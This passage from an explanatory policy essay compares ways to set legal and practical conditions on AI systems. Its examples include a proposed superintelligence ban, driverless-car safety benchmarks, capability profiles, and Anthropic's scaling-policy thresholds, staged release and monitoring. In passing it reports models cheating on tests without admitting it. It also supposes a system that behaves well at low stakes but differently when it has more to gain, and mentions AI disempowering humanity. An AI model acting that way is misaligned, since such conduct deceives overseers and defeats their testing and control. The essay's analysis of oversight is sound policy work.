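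Companies could also dispute the label itself by dividing the domains differently. Suppose a prosecutor lists ten domains and shows that a system matches people in six, which is most of them. One of the other four is caring for people, which the company's lawyers argue is really five domains: nursing, counselling, childcare, teaching and looking after the old. The system then matches people in six of 14 domains, which is not most. Neither list is obviously wrong. American courts sometimes resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so loose wording that sponsors chose to cover more systems may cover fewer.

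Legislators could fix much of this by stating which people a system must match, having an agency publish and update the list of tasks, and reserving prison for developers who ignore a direct order to stop. The first company to break the rules unknowingly would then be ordered to stop rather than prosecuted.

### Naming the danger

The other part of Sanders and Casar's definition covers systems able to disempower humanity, and it involves no comparison with humans. A system that was bad at poetry and child care would still count if it could take control of governments and armies. This test is closer to what most supporters of a ban fear, and it doesn't depend on how domains are divided up.

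Sanders and Casar join the two parts with "or", so a dangerous system is covered even if it is bad at most tasks. S. 2938 requires every characteristic on its list, so it could leave such a system out. This narrower wording would be a serious mistake in a ban, but it matters less in a bill under which officials only test systems and give advice.

The danger is also hard to test for. Testers can't let a system try to disempower humanity, so they would have to measure abilities it would probably need, such as breaking into computers, and then guess whether those abilities would be enough. The answer would depend partly on everyone else's defences. A system that could do little against well-protected power grids and armies might succeed against neglected ones, so an unchanged system could become illegal because defences had weakened.

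"Undermining" the US government is another phrase open to interpretation. AI is already better than professional canvassers at changing minds in a written conversation, and an ambitious prosecutor might argue that a system able to sway an election could undermine a government. But the rest of the sentence is about disempowering humanity, so a court would probably look for something much more drastic than swaying an election.

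Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to give people substantial help in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Such abilities are easier to test for than disempowerment, but a literal reading of "deceive" could apply to current models immediately, since several have cheated in tests and not admitted it. These characteristics might therefore determine whether the bill bans Claude Fable 5.2, even if the comparison with humans didn't.

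A rule could also require human control of every AI system, however intelligent. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree on this principle and proposed an international compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Under such a rule, officials would have to decide what counts as control, but not whether a hospital's system was more intelligent than its doctors. A doctor who is allowed to overrule the system but approves everything it suggests does not really control it, so an inspector would have to look at what she does when it is wrong.

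## Conditions tied to a task or a danger

A hospital that wants an AI system to read its chest scans can set a condition about that task without needing to know whether the system is more intelligent than its doctors. A usable condition of this kind specifies the task, the comparison class, the measure, the margin, the evidence and who decides. The table gives these details for an imaginary hospital and for driverless cars in Great Britain, where the government has published draft safety principles.

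| | Reading scans | Driverless cars in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Chest scans of adults at this hospital | Driving within the limits that the designers set |
| Comparison class | The hospital's own radiologists | Careful and competent human drivers |
| Measure | Missed tumours and false alarms per thousand scans | How the car behaves, for instance around hazards |
| Margin | A fifth fewer of each | None, since equal is enough |
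| Evidence | 20,000 scans that the radiologists have also read | Simulations, test tracks and real roads |
| Who decides | The medical director | The Secretary of State for Transport |

People could argue about any of these entries, but they would be arguing about scans or driving and not about what intelligence is.

### Careful and competent drivers

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write safety principles for driverless cars. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes how hard it was to choose what kind of driver to compare the cars with. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had asked the public about three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident,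 and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. People in government workshops liked the phrase better once they understood this, though many still found it ambiguous. The draft therefore describes how a careful and competent driver behaves. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services.

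Some people had asked for a number instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined, partly because British trials are too small to produce the evidence. In the American cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. By a rough calculation, average human drivers would have an 81% chance of covering a million miles without one, so a British trial that did the same would be weak evidence that its cars were safer. The cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash before we could be 95% confident that they were safer than those drivers.

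Crash figures also arrive too late for an official who must decide before the cars are in general use. Examiners can test behaviour first, and the government must then publish a yearly report on how the cars are doing, which seems the right order. But the draft's phrase "considerate around pedestrians" is about as vague as "greatly exceeds" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It works better in practice because driving examiners have judged such things for decades, and their agency has already helped adapt their methods to driverless cars.

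### Whether slightly better is good enough

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled how many Americans would die on the roads if driverless cars went on sale at different levels of safety. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios.

| | Launch early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
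| Year when they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very few of the extra lives saved come from the cars being 10% safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of the miles that year would have saved about 370 of them. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would have saved about 26,600. An early launch saves more lives mainly because it makes cars that safe and that common arrive sooner. Cars improve by driving, and people take decades to replace the ones they own. Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios, and launching early saved more lives in the long run in all of them.

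This is a strong argument against demanding a large margin, but it relies on the cars continuing to improve and on each failure being small. A crash kills a few people, and engineers can then fix the fault. If a single failure could kill millions, a 10% advantage on an ordinary day would be a poor reason to launch. Even for cars, Kalra thinks the right bar is somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither he nor the company had influenced the research.)

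### How Waymo's human benchmark works

In 2017 there was no accepted way to tell whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver. Waymo now publishes a detailed comparison. Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo must report its own crashes to the federal government, so the 0.67 is fairly easy to establish. The 3.77 depends on several choices:

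- Waymo takes police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the kinds of road it uses.
- It raises the human figure because police never hear about an estimated 32% of crashes with injuries.
- It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.
- It includes all human drivers, even drunk ones.

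Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and it finds 82% fewer of those.

Including every driver is more questionable, because it sets a lower standard than the British one. Waymo explains that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But they would beat Waymo's cars only if they had less than 18% as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. That seems unlikely, because these figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and careful drivers have those too.

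The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found similar overall results in four cities. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 68% reduction in crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% lower, and gives results for individual cities, which look very different from Waymo's results for those cities.

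| | Crashes people would report to the police (IIHS) | Crashes with injuries (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | Slightly more, on a small sample | 84% fewer |

San Francisco's reduction is much smaller than Phoenix's on one measure and larger on the other. The two studies built their human benchmarks separately, which may explain part of the difference. A rule that required only "fewer crashes than human drivers" would let a company choose whichever figure suited it, so the drafters need to name the measure before anyone sees the results.

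Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. To decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough, the company relies on a safety case rather than the 82% figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable.

### A failure that the average left out

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

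The 82% figure couldn't show whether these cars belonged on freeways. It covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives past road workers and happens to miss them. Waymo's cars also share their software. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, we learn little about the next driver, but three Waymo cars made the same mistake in the same place, and the rest of the fleet might well have made it too.

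The department said that similar incidents had happened on 18 May. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that they had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

The ban may have made some passengers less safe, if they took human-driven cars on the freeway instead. Nobody has enough data to know whether it did. Still, the decision looks reasonable because it was narrow and easy to undo. Waymo's cars could still use other streets, and the ban will end once the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

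Both incidents would also have breached the British draft principles, which require driverless cars to respect roadworks and respond safely to the emergency services, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A condition based on an average therefore also needs a list of failures that are unacceptable however good the average is.

### Matching a system to a job

Few jobs have records as good as police crash reports. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing an AI system's ability profile with the demands of a job.

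They began with 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two AI models rated how much each question demanded of abilities such as planning and language, on a scale from 0 to 5. Six AI systems from Google and OpenAI then answered the questions. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistical model estimated each system's level on eight groups of abilities. If $c_k$ is a system's level on ability $k$ and $D_k$ is the question's demand for it, the system's margin is

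$$m_k = c_k - D_k.$$

A system with a large margin on every ability that a question needs will probably answer it correctly, but a poor margin on even one of them can make a correct answer unlikely. Prunty and colleagues compare measuring abilities this way to finding out how high an athlete can jump, which is more useful than knowing that she clears 85% of her jumps at unknown heights.

Separately, 410 employees picked the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities that it needed most. The points became weights $w_k$, and a system's suitability $S$ for an activity is a weighted geometric mean, which on the scale used for $c_k$ is just

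$$\log S = \sum_k w_k\, c_k.$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order of the systems hardly changed between activities because nearly all of them relied on the same core of memory, language and planning. An employer choosing among these six systems could have used a single overall ranking and chosen almost as well. This supports the view that general intelligence is a useful idea, at least for comparing AI systems with one another.

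But the score doesn't show whether any of the systems can do the job, because the employees said how *important* each ability was, not what level of it the work required. Suppose a hospital receptionist's work is 80% language and 20% planning. A system with a level of 5 in language and 1 in planning scores 4.2, and a system with 3.9 in both scores 3.9. If the work needs a planning level of 2, only the system with the lower score can do it.

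Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the scores only for choosing which systems to try out, much as an employer might use an aptitude test before a probationary period. They checked their method on simulated test-takers but not against anyone's performance at work. They tested the six systems without tools and mostly on text, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. They also did not measure speed, which can matter as much as accuracy. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car, which has to recognise a hazard in time to avoid it.

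### Thresholds for danger

A system can be suitable for a job and still be dangerous when someone else uses it. Several AI companies have therefore written safety frameworks with thresholds based on the harm a system could do or help someone do. These thresholds are defined in terms of a danger, as is the part of the Sanders and Casar bill about disempowering humanity.

One threshold in Anthropic's framework covers AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic describes as "doubling the rate of progress", so that two years' worth of advances would take one. The danger is that AI might improve faster than anyone could make it safe. This threshold has a clear task and margin, and nobody has to decide whether the system is more intelligent than the researchers.

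Testing it is harder, because nobody can run the same year of research twice, once with the AI and once without. Anthropic has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of research skill and estimates of how much its models contribute. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of about 1.35. The factor would reach 2 only if the share were 50%. The real factor could be lower, because work that Claude leads still takes time and supervision, or higher, because Claude also helps with the rest. So even a precise figure for Claude's share would not settle whether the company had reached the threshold.

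A policy can let a developer deploy a system that has crossed a threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones. This is more flexible than a ban, and it gives a developer a reason to build the safeguards early.

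A company that writes its own condition can also rewrite it when the condition becomes inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the organisers of a critical public statement that November complained that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary and says the revision was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviewers, which help but don't remove the problem. Governments can make these conditions harder to rewrite, and GovAI notes that such frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and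 the European Union.

### Tasks that nobody listed

A driverless taxi only drives, but a general-purpose assistant might translate a lease, book a flight, look at a photograph of a rash and move money between accounts. Nobody could write a condition for everything people will ask it to do. Prunty and colleagues think it highly likely that a deployed system will encounter combinations of demands that its testers never tried.

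Combinations are a problem even when the list of tasks is complete. If a company approves an assistant for 50 tasks one at a time, there are 1,225 pairs of tasks that it may never have tested together. Reading email and paying invoices might each be safe, but an assistant that does both might pay a fake invoice that a stranger has emailed. So a stack of separate approvals may never add up to the trust we place in a good deputy, whom we leave in charge because we expect her to handle things we haven't thought of. People who want a condition about general intelligence are right that task-by-task approval lacks this. (Intelligence alone wouldn't supply it either, since we trust the deputy partly because we know what she cares about.)

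One reply is to limit what the system may do. This is easy for a car, which can detect when it is approaching a freeway. It is harder for an assistant, because a customer who is booking a flight may ask whether she is well enough to travel. Restricting an assistant's access works better than restricting its topics. An assistant with no access to the bank account can't pay a fake invoice, whatever it reads, though it could still convince an employee to pay. Limits also have a drawback, because many customers choose a general-purpose system so that they can use it for things nobody planned.

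Developers can also release a system in stages. Paoletto describes how Waymo begins with closed courses and then gradually expands its testing on public roads. An office could let an assistant pay bills of up to £100, and raise the limit if all goes well. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ cases without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 faultless payments, that limit is 1 in 1,000. If the developer then sells the assistant to companies that together make a million payments a day, the evidence is still consistent with almost 1,000 serious mistakes a day. Staged release is good at revealing common faults but not rare ones. It reveals even less about a system that behaves well while the stakes are low but would behave differently once it had more to gain.

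Monitoring can find some of the faults that testing missed, if somebody notices them. A car crash leaves visible damage and usually a police report, but bad pension advice may go unnoticed for twenty years. Even for cars, IIHS found that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models.

Once someone has noticed a fault, the damage depends on how fast they can stop the system. California's ban came six days after the first November incident. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and one in 10,000 does harm. It will do harm 700 times if someone stops it after a week, and 36,500 times if that takes a year. Stopping a system also requires a fallback. A hospital that has let all its radiologists go can't switch off the system that reads its scans, however good its monitoring is.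 Some actions can't be undone, such as releasing a model that anyone can download, or a virus designed with its help.

Together, these replies are good enough for most of what hospitals and offices want from AI. A hospital can add one task at a time, keep a few radiologists in practice and never need to trust the system in general. The replies are much weaker for a system that has broad access, works faster than people can check and could do permanent harm. Before deploying such a system, its developer would need evidence about how it behaves in situations nobody planned for, which a list of approved tasks cannot provide.
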